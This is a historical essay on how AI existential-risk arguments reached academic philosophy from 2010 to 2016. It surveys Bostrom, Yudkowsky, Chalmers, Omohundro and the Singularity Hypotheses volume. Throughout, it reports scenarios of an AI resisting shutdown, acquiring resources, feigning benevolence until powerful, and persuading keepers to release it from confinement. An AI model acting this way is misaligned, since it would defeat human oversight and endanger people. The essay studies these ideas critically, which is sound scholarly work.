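# Early Academic Venues for AI Risk Arguments in Philosophy, 2010 to 2016

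## The AI risk argument and its academic standing around 2010

Some philosophers and computer scientists think that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could destroy humanity or take control of the future from humans. They call such a danger an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The idea is older than the computer, and a statistician described its central mechanism in print in the 1960s, but academic philosophers rarely discussed it. Between 2010 and 2016, the argument began to appear regularly in academic philosophy for the first time, through a few conferences, edited volumes and journal issues.

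Much of the early writing came from two organisations. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 (Burden 2023, *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*). It was a small Californian research group outside any university, and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005 to study existential risks and other large questions about humanity's prospects. The computing-and-philosophy associations, chiefly the International Association for Computing and Philosophy and its European counterpart, had a wider purpose and held regular conferences where philosophers and computer scientists could present work to each other.

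### The argument in four steps

The AI risk argument has four steps: machines may come to exceed human intelligence, they may do so quickly, their goals need not be human goals, and humans may then lose control. Bostrom's 2003 paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which he described as a cartoonish sketch, already contained all four.

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Bostrom excluded the chess computer Deep Blue because it was good at only one thing. He also excluded corporations and the scientific community, which do much that no individual can but are too loosely joined to count as one intellect. He argued that nobody had good grounds for treating the chance that superintelligence would arrive within some living person's lifetime as negligible, though he offered no proof that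 anyone would build one. Given the stakes, he argued, even a small probability deserved thought.

An obvious objection was that AI researchers had been promising human-level machines since the 1950s. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Singularity Institute report, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) answered that past failures do not guarantee permanent failure, and that researchers now had better algorithms, faster hardware, enormous datasets and more knowledge of neuroscience. They also conceded that nobody knew how to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with general ability across tasks, and that nobody could be confident it would arrive within a few decades. The argument's first step is therefore only a claim about what is possible, so it is easier to accept than the rest.

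Speed matters because a slow change would leave people time to notice a badly behaved machine and correct it. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) proposed a mechanism for rapid change. He imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design a still better one, and so on. Good called the resulting rapid rise in machine intelligence an intelligence explosion. "Singularity" is an older and looser name for the explosion and the social break that its proponents expect to follow.

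Good's reasoning shows how improvement could continue, but it doesn't establish that improvement would be quick. Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote that each improvement makes an AI a better researcher, but that later improvements are harder to find because the easiest come first. In a simple model, the balance between these two effects determines whether the total gain has a limit. Suppose the first improvement has size 1 and each improvement makes possible another that is *r* times as large. The total gain is 1 + *r* + *r*² + …, which never exceeds 1/(1 − *r*) for any *r* below 1. If *r* is 0.5, all the later improvements together add no more than the first one did. If *r* is 1 or more, the total grows without limit.

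Yudkowsky and colleagues admitted that the rate was hard to estimate, and their reasons for expecting a high one were indirect. If software is the bottleneck, by the time someone writes the right program there may be enough spare hardware to run many fast copies of it. Humans are also probably just the first species able to produce a technological civilisation, so there is no reason to treat their intelligence as a ceiling. Bostrom thought that going from human level to superintelligence might take days rather than years, because it looked much easier than reaching human level. These arguments make a high rate plausible, but they give a reader who expects steeply diminishing returns no strong reason to change their mind.

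Even a sudden superintelligence would be a great benefit if it pursued human welfare, but the third step of the argument is that it might pursue almost anything. Bostrom's example was a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which turns first the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. Yudkowsky (2006), in a draft book chapter, attributed the contrary expectation to anthropomorphism, since people predict other minds by imagining themselves in the same position. This works among humans, whose evolved brains are alike, but two AI designs might resemble each other less than a person resembles a petunia. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) later gave the name "orthogonality thesis" to the general claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal.

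Bostrom thought that a very intelligent machine would keep its goal even if it noticed that the goal was absurd. An agent whose goal is X judges every option by how much X will result, including the option of changing its goal. Switching to Y would usually result in less X, so the agent keeps the goal it has. Yudkowsky and colleagues made the same point with Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that he knew would make him want to kill. By this reasoning, a friendly machine would also stay friendly, which is why these writers cared so much about the goals a machine starts with.

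Bostrom himself stated that the reasoning applies only to a system with a definite top goal. People often don't have one. Burden notes that humans, the most generally intelligent species known, do not obviously choose their actions to maximise anything, and that nobody knows whether a superintelligence would. Someone who doubts that it would can accept the first two steps and still dispute the claim that a machine would keep a bad goal.

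The last step of the argument connects odd goals with human ruin. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that systems with harmless goals may still behave harmfully, because sufficiently advanced AI will develop certain "drives" unless its designers take care to prevent them. These include self-preservation and acquiring resources. A machine built to make paperclips, for example, can make more of them if it keeps running and has more energy. Bostrom later called a similar idea the instrumental convergence thesis. Humans need energy and materials too, so Yudkowsky and colleagues saw the danger in an AI's indifference to people and dismissed robot rebellions as science fiction. They argued that if a superintelligence found other uses for the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy, people would probably not survive. They added that an unsafe system might imitate benevolence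 until it was powerful, since its makers would otherwise destroy it. If that is right, good behaviour during testing is weak evidence of safety.

Good had already considered the suggestion that people could simply switch the machine off. In a 1970 passage, he imagined a machine that recommends its own operators, picks older men with no fear of losing their jobs, advises paying them well, and eventually replaces them with robots. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline on the community blog LessWrong, reprints the passage. Bostrom thought that even a machine on an isolated computer, with only a text interface, might persuade its keepers to release it. He cited preliminary experimental evidence for this, but it was a web page by Yudkowsky about a role-playing exercise in which a human played the AI, which is very weak support for such a claim.

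Good, Bostrom and Yudkowsky did not conclude that people should give up on AI. Bostrom recommended building superintelligence as soon as possible, with great care, because he thought it could protect humanity from other dangers such as advanced nanotechnology. Yudkowsky called the aim "Friendly AI", meaning an AI whose makers have reliably given it benevolent goals.

### Where the argument had appeared

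Good described the intelligence explosion in a paper in *Advances in Computers*, a respectable technical series, but most of the paper is a theory of how the brain stores memory and meaning. The section on ultraintelligent machines and their value takes up about four of nearly sixty pages. Good opened by saying that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. He wrote that the machine would be the last invention people need to make, and gave his warning as a proviso, that the machine be docile enough to explain how to control it.

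The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge brought the word "singularity" into wider use with a 1993 essay he presented at a symposium co-sponsored by NASA. Not all established scientists responded kindly. Burden quotes the astronomer Martin Rees, who placed Vinge and the futurist Ray Kurzweil at or beyond the edge of "the visionary fringe" and compared belief in the singularity to belief in the Rapture.

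Meanwhile, the detailed discussion took place online. According to lukeprog, the extropians mailing list, which started in 1991, was where Bostrom, Yudkowsky and others tried out many ideas that they later published, though subscribers had agreed to keep the early exchanges private. The Singularity Institute published its own long reports, including Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, on how to design a benevolent goal system. In 2008 Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson, a sceptic, in dozens of blog posts about how sudden and how concentrated an AI takeoff would be. Outsiders could read the reports and blog posts, but no journal editor or referee had approved any of this material.

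Yudkowsky wrote two chapters of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Oxford University Press published in 2008. One covered the psychological biases that distort judgements about disasters. The other, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), set out the case for Friendly AI, and Yudkowsky told readers to treat it as the new standard introduction in place of *Creating Friendly AI*. In his draft, he explained that he cited few references because, to the best of his knowledge, there were no major works on the subject. Publication by Oxford gave the argument more academic standing than it had before. But Bostrom was one of the book's two editors and had commented on the draft, so the chapter's inclusion is weak evidence of what philosophers outside that circle thought.

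The 2010 Singularity Institute report ends with six recommended readings, none of which appeared in a mainstream philosophy journal, although the people who compiled the list had good reason to include one if they could. Three of the readings are by Bostrom and appeared in the online *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, a collection from a small press in Palo Alto, and a volume from a systems-research institute in Ontario. The others are Yudkowsky's chapter, Omohundro's paper in the proceedings of the first AGI conference, and an article on extinction risk in the journal *Risk Analysis*.

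AI researchers were no more receptive. Yudkowsky thought that even talking openly about human-level machines was daring in that field, and that talking about superhuman ones would have seemed ridiculous. A notable exception was the standard AI textbook, in which Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig summarised Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter and its advice to design friendliness in from the start. The encyclopedia entry *Friendly artificial intelligence* quotes the passage. In July 2009, Singularity Institute authors presented two papers at the European Conference on Computing and Philosophy, including one on arms control and intelligence explosions.

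### What philosophers of AI discussed instead

Philosophers had been writing about AI for decades, mostly on topics other than its risks. Müller (2012), in his *Introduction* to a special volume of the journal *Minds and Machines*, divided the classical debates into those about whether AI is possible at all, often phrased as "Can machines think?", and those about whether a machine can do some particular thing. The background to both was the view that thinking is computation over representations, so a suitably programmed computer could in principle have a mind.

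John Searle attacked that view in 1980 with the Chinese room thought experiment. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he matches the shapes of the characters against the rules and passes back answers that a native speaker would accept. Searle argued that the man does everything a computer does when it runs a program, yet understands no Chinese, so running a program is not enough for understanding. Many critics replied that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese even if the man doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules, work without the room, and still understand nothing.

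The dispute over Searle's Chinese room does not affect most of the AI risk argument, whoever is right. Whether a machine that plans and acts effectively is dangerous depends on what it does, and Searle stipulates that his room produces all the right outputs.

Hubert Dreyfus raised a difficulty for the first step. From the 1960s onward he argued that human intelligence rests on having a body and on practical familiarity with a world, and that no list of facts and rules can replace these. An experienced driver notices what matters on the road without searching through facts about it. If Dreyfus was right, researchers who relied on explicit rules and representations would never reach human-level AI, let alone pass it. His argument leaves open what machines of a different design could do.

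Machine ethics, the project of building moral rules or moral reasoning into machines, was closest in subject to the risk argument, but its practitioners mostly had near-term systems in mind. *AGI 2008*, the proceedings that carried Omohundro's paper (edited by Wang, Goertzel and Franklin, 2008), also contains a paper by the roboticist Ronald Arkin on governing lethal behaviour in robots. Arkin's problem was how to keep an armed robot within the laws of war, which arises even for machines with no general intelligence. Bostrom and Yudkowsky's handbook chapter *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, written soon afterwards, covers both subjects, starting with near-term issues and ending with machines more intelligent than people.

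### How academic work gets into print

Philosophers judge a publication partly by how it was selected, and selection methods varied among the venues of 2010 to 2016. A conference volume, or proceedings, is a book of papers from a meeting. The organisers usually select speakers from short abstracts or full drafts, and may select again before printing. An invited paper is written at the request of an organiser or editor, who chooses the author for their reputation or out of interest in the topic, and it often faces little competition.

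In a guest-edited special issue, a journal lets an outside editor run one issue. The guest editor picks the theme, finds the authors and commonly oversees the refereeing. The papers carry the journal's name, although its regular editors may have had only a small part in choosing them. Under double-blind review, specialist referees chosen by the editor judge a paper without knowing who wrote it, and the author doesn't learn who they are. Acceptance after double-blind review is better evidence that strangers found the work competent, though it doesn't show that they agreed with it. In a field this small, a referee could often guess the author. The categories also overlap, since a special issue can consist of invited papers from a conference, and a guest editor can send invited papers out for blind review.

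The main venues were these:

- European Conference on Computing and Philosophy, 2010
- *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, 2010
- Philosophy and Theory of Artificial Intelligence (PT-AI), Thessaloniki, 2011
- *Minds and Machines*, special issue, 2012
- *Singularity Hypotheses*, 2012
- AGI-Impacts, Oxford, 2012
- *Philosophy and Theory of Artificial Intelligence*, 2013
- PT-AI, Oxford, 2013
- *Journal of Experimental and Theoretical Artificial Intelligence* (JETAI), special issue, 2014
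- *Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, 2016
- *Fundamental Issues of Artificial Intelligence*, 2016

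## The singularity debate: conference papers, Chalmers's article and the 2012 Springer volume

In 2009, writers from the Singularity Institute began presenting parts of the AI risk argument at computing-and-philosophy conferences. *Machine Ethics and Superintelligence* (Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton 2009), presented at the Asia-Pacific conference in Tokyo, argued that people working on machine ethics relied on assumptions that would fail for a superintelligence. The three-page paper borrows the writer Gary Drescher's distinction between situation-action machines and choice machines. A situation-action machine follows rules that pair each stimulus with a response, so any goals it has are implicit in the rules. A choice machine assigns a value to each possible outcome, weights these values by probability, and takes the action with the highest total. Situation-action machines cope badly with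 situations their designers did not foresee, while a choice machine can work out a new action from its goals.

Shulman and colleagues thought that machine ethicists could settle for something close to a rule-following machine only by making four assumptions. The first was that a machine cannot alter its own design. A superintelligence might do so, and its makers would therefore have to give it goals that it would not want to rewrite. The second was that people would stay more powerful than machines, and so could make cooperation worth a machine's while. A machine strong enough to impose its preferences would have to want what people want as an end in itself. The third was that engineers can test a machine in conditions close to those where it will work, as they normally can with a robot. But a machine that becomes far more capable meets new options and incentives, and goals that once produced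 harmless behaviour might then produce a catastrophe. The fourth was that designers could find and fix their mistakes through a gradual, supervised process, which an intelligence explosion could cut short.

They concluded that very capable machines should be choice machines whose values fully reflect those of humanity, but admitted that this would be difficult, partly because people cannot observe what causes their own moral intuitions. On the likelihood of superintelligence, they mostly cited other writers, including Bostrom, Kurzweil and Yudkowsky. A machine ethicist who doubted those writers would have found little here to persuade them, but could see exactly where existing work would stop applying if the writers were right.

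### Why intelligence might not bring kindness

Someone could accept all of this and still hope that a very intelligent machine would be kind. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), a survey of objections to the risk argument, traces this hope to the observation that humans became less violent and more inclusive as their cultures advanced. Fox and Shulman examined this hope in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, a paper for the October 2010 European Conference on Computing and Philosophy in Munich. They considered three ways intelligence might lead to benevolence: an agent might find kindness useful, have a lasting kind disposition, or come to value human welfare for its own sake.

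*Benevolence*, a LessWrong wiki entry by JoshuaFox (2012), explained that people cooperate because they expect favours in return, want a good reputation, or live in societies that punish misbehaviour. All of these reasons depend on other people's ability to give or withhold something that matters.

In a standard model of repeated dealings, whether an agent does better by cooperating depends partly on what happens to it after it cheats. Suppose it gets 3 points in every round in which it cooperates. If it cheats, it gets 5 points once and then *P* points in every later round, because its partner stops cooperating or punishes it. Let *d*, a number between 0 and 1, be how much the agent values each round relative to the one before. Cooperating is at least as good as cheating if 3/(1 − *d*) ≥ 5 + *dP*/(1 − *d*), which simplifies to *d* ≥ 2/(5 − *P*) when *P* is below 5. When *P* is 1, any agent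 that values the next round at least half as much as the present one will cooperate. When *P* is 3 or more, cheating is always better. People could do little to punish a superintelligence and could offer it little that it could not take, so its *P* would be high. Fox therefore thought that a machine would find kindness to humans useful only while the two had roughly equal power.

An agent can do even better by having a dependably kind character that others can recognise, because people look for partners who would not cheat even when nobody is watching. But this too helps only an agent that needs partners. A superintelligence with little need of human help would gain little by becoming or staying trustworthy.

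Fox also considered a change he attributed to Kant, in which someone who was kind for selfish reasons learns to value kindness for its own sake. He thought a powerful machine was unlikely to change this way, because giving up a goal is usually a poor way to achieve it. Bostrom had earlier used the same reasoning about absurd goals, and it again applies only to agents with a definite top goal.

The transhumanist writer Lincoln Cannon pressed this point after hearing Fox present the argument. Cannon (2010), in *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?*, observed that people, and even existing computer programs, have competing goals and act on different ones in different contexts. He doubted that an intelligence too rigid to do this would count as a superintelligence. He also objected to Fox's use of horses to illustrate the limits of instrumental kindness, because the animal rights movement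 was gaining influence. That movement's growth shows that humans can extend their sympathy to creatures with no power over them, but it is weak evidence about machines, which may have no sympathy to begin with.

Cannon nevertheless agreed with the conclusion that people should build benevolence into a superintelligence rather than wait for benevolence to appear. That conclusion is modest, since Fox and Shulman could be right that intelligence does not guarantee kindness even if most intelligent machines turned out to be kind. More recently, Dung's *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* defended the stronger claim that a superintelligence with final goals that are bad for humanity would usually keep them, however good its moral judgement.

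### Chalmers's article and the replies

David Chalmers, one of the best-known living philosophers of mind, published *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* in 2010. He had given a similar talk at the Singularity Institute's annual summit the year before. Most of the article's arguments were already familiar to readers of Good, Bostrom and Yudkowsky. A LessWrong summary, *David Chalmers' "The Singularity"*, predicted that writers on the singularity would be glad to have a peer-reviewed article by a leading philosopher to cite.

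Chalmers restated Good's argument with three terms. "AI" means a machine of human-level intelligence, "AI+" one above human level, and "AI++" one far above it, at least as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises are that there will be AI before long, that AI will soon lead to AI+, and that AI+ will soon lead to AI++. It follows that there will be AI++ before too long. Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon" to mean within decades.

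Each premise holds only "absent defeaters". Chalmers counted people choosing not to build the machines, or preventing others from doing so, as defeaters, and he expected the main obstacles to be motivational. The LessWrong summary explains defeaters more narrowly, as global catastrophes such as a nuclear war or an asteroid impact. The "absent defeaters" qualification makes the argument much easier to defend, because it becomes a claim about what people and machines could do if nothing stopped them. It also makes the argument less useful as a forecast, since a government ban on the research would count as a defeater and the premises could still be true.

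Chalmers supported the first premise by arguing that a sufficiently detailed simulation of a brain would behave as the brain does, as long as the brain is a mechanical system. He avoided Searle's objection by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone. He also reasoned that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people should be able to produce it too. He based the second premise on extendible methods, which yield more intelligent systems when people develop them further. Machine learning is probably extendible, but brain simulation may not be, because an accurate copy of a human brain is only as intelligent as the original. The third premise is Good's own step, and it faces the same difficulty about diminishing returns.

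Chalmers then asked how people could make the outcome good. If Hume was right that reason does not determine what an agent wants, designers would have to choose a machine's values with great care. They would have less control if Kant was right that reason constrains an agent's ends, but a more rational machine would then have better values. Fox and Shulman had in effect sided with Hume, and Chalmers mostly assumed Hume's view but left Kant's open. He also considered confining the machine to a virtual world. A perfectly sealed world would be useless because people could learn nothing from the machine, but a machine that could communicate might persuade people to release it, as Bostrom had warned.

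In 2012 the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published replies to Chalmers's article in two double issues, and Chalmers answered them in the second. The contributors included the philosophers Daniel Dennett, Jesse Prinz and Barry Dainton, the psychologist Susan Blackmore, the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield, and the AI researchers Marcus Hutter, Drew McDermott, Jürgen Schmidhuber and Murray Shanahan. Kurzweil and Hanson also contributed, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, wrote about how to confine a dangerous machine.

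Shulman and Bostrom's reply examined the appeal to evolution, which takes the fact that intelligence evolved on Earth as evidence that producing it is not too hard. Any beings able to consider the question would find that intelligence had evolved on their own planet, even if this happened on only one planet in a trillion. Supporters of the first premise therefore need other evidence, such as how often separate lineages evolved similar abilities. Shulman and Bostrom were both closely associated with the risk argument, which makes it notable that they published a problem with one of its supports.

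### The making of *Singularity Hypotheses*

Meanwhile, the computer scientist Amnon Eden was preparing a book. He had organised a track of talks on the singularity at the European conferences of 2009 and 2010. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy, Part I*, recalled that none of the speakers thought people should ignore the risks of AI, and that the organisers concluded that a proper debate had not yet happened. In October 2010 he and three philosophers, James Moor, Johnny Søraker and Eric Steinhart, issued a call for essays. According to Eden, they invited almost every scientist and philosopher who had studied the subject.

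*Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Moor and colleagues, 2012) is a Springer book of twenty chapters, with an overview followed by four parts. The first part covers whether machines will become superintelligent, and the second covers the dangers if they do. The third covers a different prospect, in which humans become superintelligent by altering their biology or running their minds on computers. The fourth contains six sceptical chapters. Eden thought that confusing dangerous machines with enhanced people had greatly muddled public debate, because writers who used "singularity" could mean either.

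Most chapters come with at least one short, signed commentary, usually by someone who disagreed. An online contents list, *The Singularity Hypothesis*, shows 21 commentaries. The six sceptical chapters drew nine of them, including three by Vernor Vinge and one each by Kurzweil and Yudkowsky. The thirteen chapters in the other three parts drew twelve. A chapter on the variety of possible minds, by Yampolskiy and Fox, has none. The book therefore printed rather more opposition per chapter to the sceptics' arguments than to the arguments for the singularity.

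Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, both of the Singularity Institute, open the first part by arguing that there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100, that there is a good chance an intelligence explosion would follow, and that an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything people value. Hanson replied that the worry had little to do with AI in particular. He argued that when change speeds up, each generation differs more from the last and conflicts between generations grow, whether the descendants are machines or people. If Hanson was right, AI is a severe case of an old problem. His comparison is somewhat weaker if the change takes days, since no earlier generation lost control of the world that quickly.

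The AI researcher Itamar Arel went much further than most other contributors, arguing that conflict with humans is inevitable if designers base AGI on reinforcement learning. A reinforcement learner adjusts its behaviour to get as much reward as it can, where reward is a signal of how well it is doing. It therefore has a reason to protect that signal from anyone who might reduce it, and people are the most likely to try. William Rapaport, a philosopher and computer scientist, wrote the commentary.

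In a footnote to *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, another chapter in the book, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) set reinforcement learners aside because such an agent might take over its own reward signal. They also suspected that it could not become superintelligent, since it does not model itself and so cannot protect or improve its own hardware. They and Arel both wrote about the danger of AI but disagreed about which machines posed it.

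### Machine ethics without common sense

Muehlhauser and Helm wrote the book's most detailed treatment of why good intentions may not be enough. They wrote of a "machine superoptimizer", meaning a machine that is very good at achieving its goals in many environments, whatever the goals are. They avoided the word "intelligence" because people associate it with honesty and other good qualities. They noted that the AI researcher J. Storrs Hall had expected machines to be more moral than humans partly because criminality correlates with low IQ in humans. But that correlation may come from human brains and societies, which a machine doesn't share.

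They then asked the reader to imagine a genie that will return in fifty years, demand a consistent set of moral principles, and enforce them throughout the universe for ever. The genie has enormous power and takes its instructions literally. If the principle is to maximise pleasure, the genie might fill the universe with copies of the smallest mind that can feel pleasure, each repeating the same experience. If the principle is to minimise human suffering, the surest method is to kill everyone painlessly.

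Muehlhauser and Helm thought that satisfying people's desires would go wrong too, although it sounds safer. A person's desires are often inconsistent, and they conflict with other people's. The genie could avoid both problems by altering human brains so that everyone wanted only to lie on the ground. Fixed rules can also fail, because every available action, including doing nothing, may break one of them. Muehlhauser and Helm favoured theories based on what people would want under ideal conditions, such as fuller knowledge, and offered this as a direction for research.

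These examples work only if the machine takes its instructions literally, and a reader may wonder why such an intelligent machine would misunderstand what people meant. Muehlhauser and Helm answer that common sense is a set of psychological traits that evolved in humans, and that designers may not reproduce it. A stronger answer is that a machine could fully understand what its makers meant and still have no goal that gives it a reason to comply.

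### Yudkowsky, Omohundro and the machine ethicists

The editors paired two chapters on dangerous machines with commentators from machine ethics. Yudkowsky's chapter on Friendly AI opens with the same warning as his 2008 chapter, that the greatest danger of AI is that people decide too early that they understand it. In 2008 he had distinguished two ways designers can fail. They may build what they intended and find that they intended the wrong thing, or build something that does not do what they think it does.

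Yudkowsky illustrated the second failure with an often-repeated story that nobody has traced to a real experiment. In the story, researchers trained a program to tell photographs of camouflaged tanks from photographs of empty forest. It performed perfectly on photographs they had held back for testing but failed on new ones. The tank photographs had all been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the program had learned to recognise the weather. He worried that a machine could learn to act friendly in the same accidental way. It would behave well while it was weak and under observation, and its makers would discover what it had actually learned only when its circumstances changed.

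Colin Allen, a philosopher who had written the book *Moral Machines* with Wendell Wallach, provided the commentary. Allen was a natural opponent because he, Wallach and Iva Smit had described building moral machines as a gradual process with plenty of testing and human supervision. Shulman and colleagues had cited their article for its assumptions about testing and gradual design, which they thought would not hold for a superintelligence.

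Engineers usually learn how to make a technology safe by using early versions of it, and a theory of safe superintelligence written before anyone knows how to build one may not apply to the machine that is eventually built. But the tank story shows that a long run of successful tests can mislead when all the tests share an unnoticed feature. The two sides disagree mainly about whether designers will get a chance to correct errors that appear late. A machine ethicist who expects machines to improve slowly can treat a late error as one more thing to fix, whereas Yudkowsky thought the first serious one might leave no chance to correct it.

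Steve Omohundro's chapter contained something closer to the approach of Allen and Wallach, who wrote its commentary together. Omohundro began with a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. The robot has a reason to resist being unplugged, because it could then no longer play. The example supports his earlier argument about drives, which he extended in a 2014 paper. He also described a strategy called "Safe-AI Scaffolding", in which designers start with tightly limited systems and use each safe system to help build the next.

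Scaffolding is gradual, so Omohundro and the machine ethicists could agree about how to proceed even if they disagreed about the danger. Like Allen's approach, it depends on each step staying small enough for people to check. An intelligence explosion would make that doubtful, though Omohundro's limits are partly meant to prevent one.

In the third part of the book, the neuroscientist Randal Koene objected to the whole idea of Friendly AI. People want AGI because it can learn and adapt, and he thought a machine that adapts while keeping an unchangeable friendly goal was a contradiction in terms. His argument overlooks that a machine can change its methods and beliefs a great deal without changing its goal. But Koene also pointed out, correctly, that nobody in 2012 knew how to build a learning system with such a stable goal. He preferred to move human minds onto computers so that people could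 keep up.

David Pearce, a philosopher who also wrote for the third part, questioned whether benevolence and friendliness to humans were the same thing. In a passage reprinted online in *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?*, Pearce (2019) imagined a superintelligence that could take up every other creature's perspective. He saw no reason for it to favour humans and doubted that a benevolent one would want meat-eating humans to go on as they are. If he was right, a superintelligence could be benevolent and still do things that most people would regard as a disaster.

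### The sceptics

The philosopher and AI researcher Selmer Bringsjord, with Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello, argued that believers in the singularity are "fideists", people who believe on faith, without rational support. They considered events that are weighty, unseen and remote in time. The standard example in Western philosophy is the miracles of Christianity. A person might believe in such an event because of a deductive argument or empirical evidence, but Bringsjord and his co-authors found that the case for the singularity fitted neither pattern. They did not claim that the singularity would never come.

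Vinge and Michael Anissimov, who worked for the Singularity Institute, wrote commentaries on the chapter. The sociologist Ted Goertzel answered it in a review that the editors reprinted on the book's website, *Singularity Hypotheses*. He complained that the sceptics had worked hard to show that nobody can prove the singularity with logical certainty, which none of the contributors had claimed to do. He thought the sceptics were the ones arguing from faith. Goertzel was not neutral, because his son Ben had co-written a chapter arguing that an intelligence explosion is probable.

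Even so, his complaint identifies a real gap. Muehlhauser and Salamon claimed only a substantial chance of human-level AI and a good chance of its possible consequences, and someone can have reasonable grounds for a probability without proof. The charge of fideism is stronger against people who are certain the singularity is coming. Critics could still ask where the probabilities come from, and in 2012 supporters had little data beyond hardware trends and expert opinion.

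In *Software Immortals: Science or Faith?*, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot made a related comparison between the hope of escaping death by becoming software and older hopes of transcending the human condition. The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen wrote the commentary. Even if Proudfoot was entirely right, the AI risk argument would still stand, since none of its four steps depends on anyone living for ever. But Kurzweil had linked the two ideas in the public mind, and a philosopher who found one of them religious might easily dismiss both.

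Other sceptics concentrated on speed. The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis pointed out that natural growth which looks exponential usually follows an S-curve, rising quickly and then levelling off near a limit. He estimated that, from the point where Kurzweil saw the curve turning sharply upward, the remaining growth was only about ten times the growth already achieved. Kurzweil and Vinge both wrote replies. An S-curve rules out endless growth, but Good's argument needed only a limit well above human intelligence, and the shape of the curve does not show where the limit is.

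The philosophers Alessio Plebe and Pietro Perconti thought that none of the philosophical objections to human-like machines succeeded, but that the recent history of AI and neuroscience suggested a slowdown. The editors also reprinted an interim report by Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, who had chaired a panel of leading AI researchers on the field's long-term future. The panel's members were generally sceptical about an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control. The report was the book's best evidence of what established AI researchers thought at the time, though it gave their opinions more than their reasons.

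The physicist Eric Chaisson offered what Eden called a powerful counterargument. Chaisson measured complexity by the energy flowing through each gram of a system per second, and found that this figure rises from galaxies to living things to societies and their machines. He accepted that change was accelerating and that something might surpass humans, but saw no reason to think this step would matter more than earlier ones. He may be right on a cosmic scale, but the arrival of humans was also only one step among many, and it was still disastrous for several other species.

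### Reception and the question of which book was first

Nazaretyan (2014) reviewed the book in four pages of *Minds and Machines*, the journal that had published Müller's special volume two years earlier. Nazaretyan came from outside the philosophy of AI. Eden counts him among the scholars of "Big History", who look for patterns from the origin of the universe to the present. The review cites two works, Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* and Nazaretyan's own book on long-range forecasting. The review shows that the editors of a philosophy journal thought their readers should know about the volume, but it is not evidence that specialists in the philosophy of AI had accepted the risk argument.

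The editors collected warmer opinions on their website, as one would expect, but some of the praise was qualified. Terry Winograd, a computer scientist at Stanford, found the arguments for and against the singularity less interesting than the fact that many serious people cared about them. David Wood, who chaired a group of London futurists, admired the book but thought that its contributors often talked past each other. Hutter was more enthusiastic. In a quotation on the publisher's page for *Singularity Hypotheses*, he welcomed the singularity as a subject that had at last become acceptable to philosophers and scientists. He had contributed to that change himself by writing one of the replies to Chalmers.

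Eden later called *Singularity Hypotheses* the first peer-reviewed collection on superintelligence. Müller, who thought the word "singularity" was discredited, presented *Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) as the first edited volume on the risks of AI. Eden's book came out well before Müller's, although the Springer volume, which has a 2012 copyright, did not go on sale until April 2013.

Müller's claim therefore depends on what counts as a book about the risks of AI. Seven of the twenty chapters in *Singularity Hypotheses* are about danger, namely the five under the heading "Concerns About Artificial Superintelligence" and those by Arel and by Muehlhauser and Salamon. Much of the rest deals with enhanced humans, the pace of technological change or the history of the universe. Müller could fairly say that he edited the first collection devoted entirely to the risks of AI, but he was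 not the first to publish a substantial group of chapters on those risks, or to print critics alongside them.

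## The 2011 Thessaloniki conference, its proceedings and Dreyfus's objection

Before Müller edited a book about the risks of AI, he organised a conference on the philosophy of AI as a whole. The first Philosophy and Theory of Artificial Intelligence conference (PT-AI) took place on 3 and 4 October 2011 at Anatolia College in Thessaloniki, where he was a professor. He wrote in PT-AI's *Call for Papers* (2011) that the agenda for the coming years was "in the air" and that the conference would try to set it. AI systems had kept improving, the old view of thinking as computation over representations had lost support, and nobody agreed on what should replace it.

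PT-AI's *Program* (2011) lists 52 talks, and Müller later reported 52 speakers, although a few people spoke twice. Three talks were hour-long keynotes. Dreyfus opened the conference by asking whether AI had arrived and whether it was what people had expected. Rolf Pfeifer, a roboticist from Zurich, spoke on embodiment, the idea that an agent's intelligence depends partly on its body. Moor, one of the editors of *Singularity Hypotheses*, closed with a talk on robot ethics. The other 49 talks were ten invited talks of 45 minutes and 39 half-hour talks, which ran three at a time.

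Bostrom gave one of the invited talks, "Superintelligence: The Control Problem", on the second afternoon. The control problem is how people could keep a superintelligence from acting against their interests. A Future of Humanity Institute (2011) programme lists a talk by him with the same title at an Oxford conference that January. In Thessaloniki he spoke at the same time as the cognitive scientist Matthias Scheutz, whose subject was whether a machine has a mind. Judging by the titles, only four of the other talks dealt with dangerous or superhuman machines or a way of building them. Yampolskiy gave two of these, and Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, both of FHI, gave one each.

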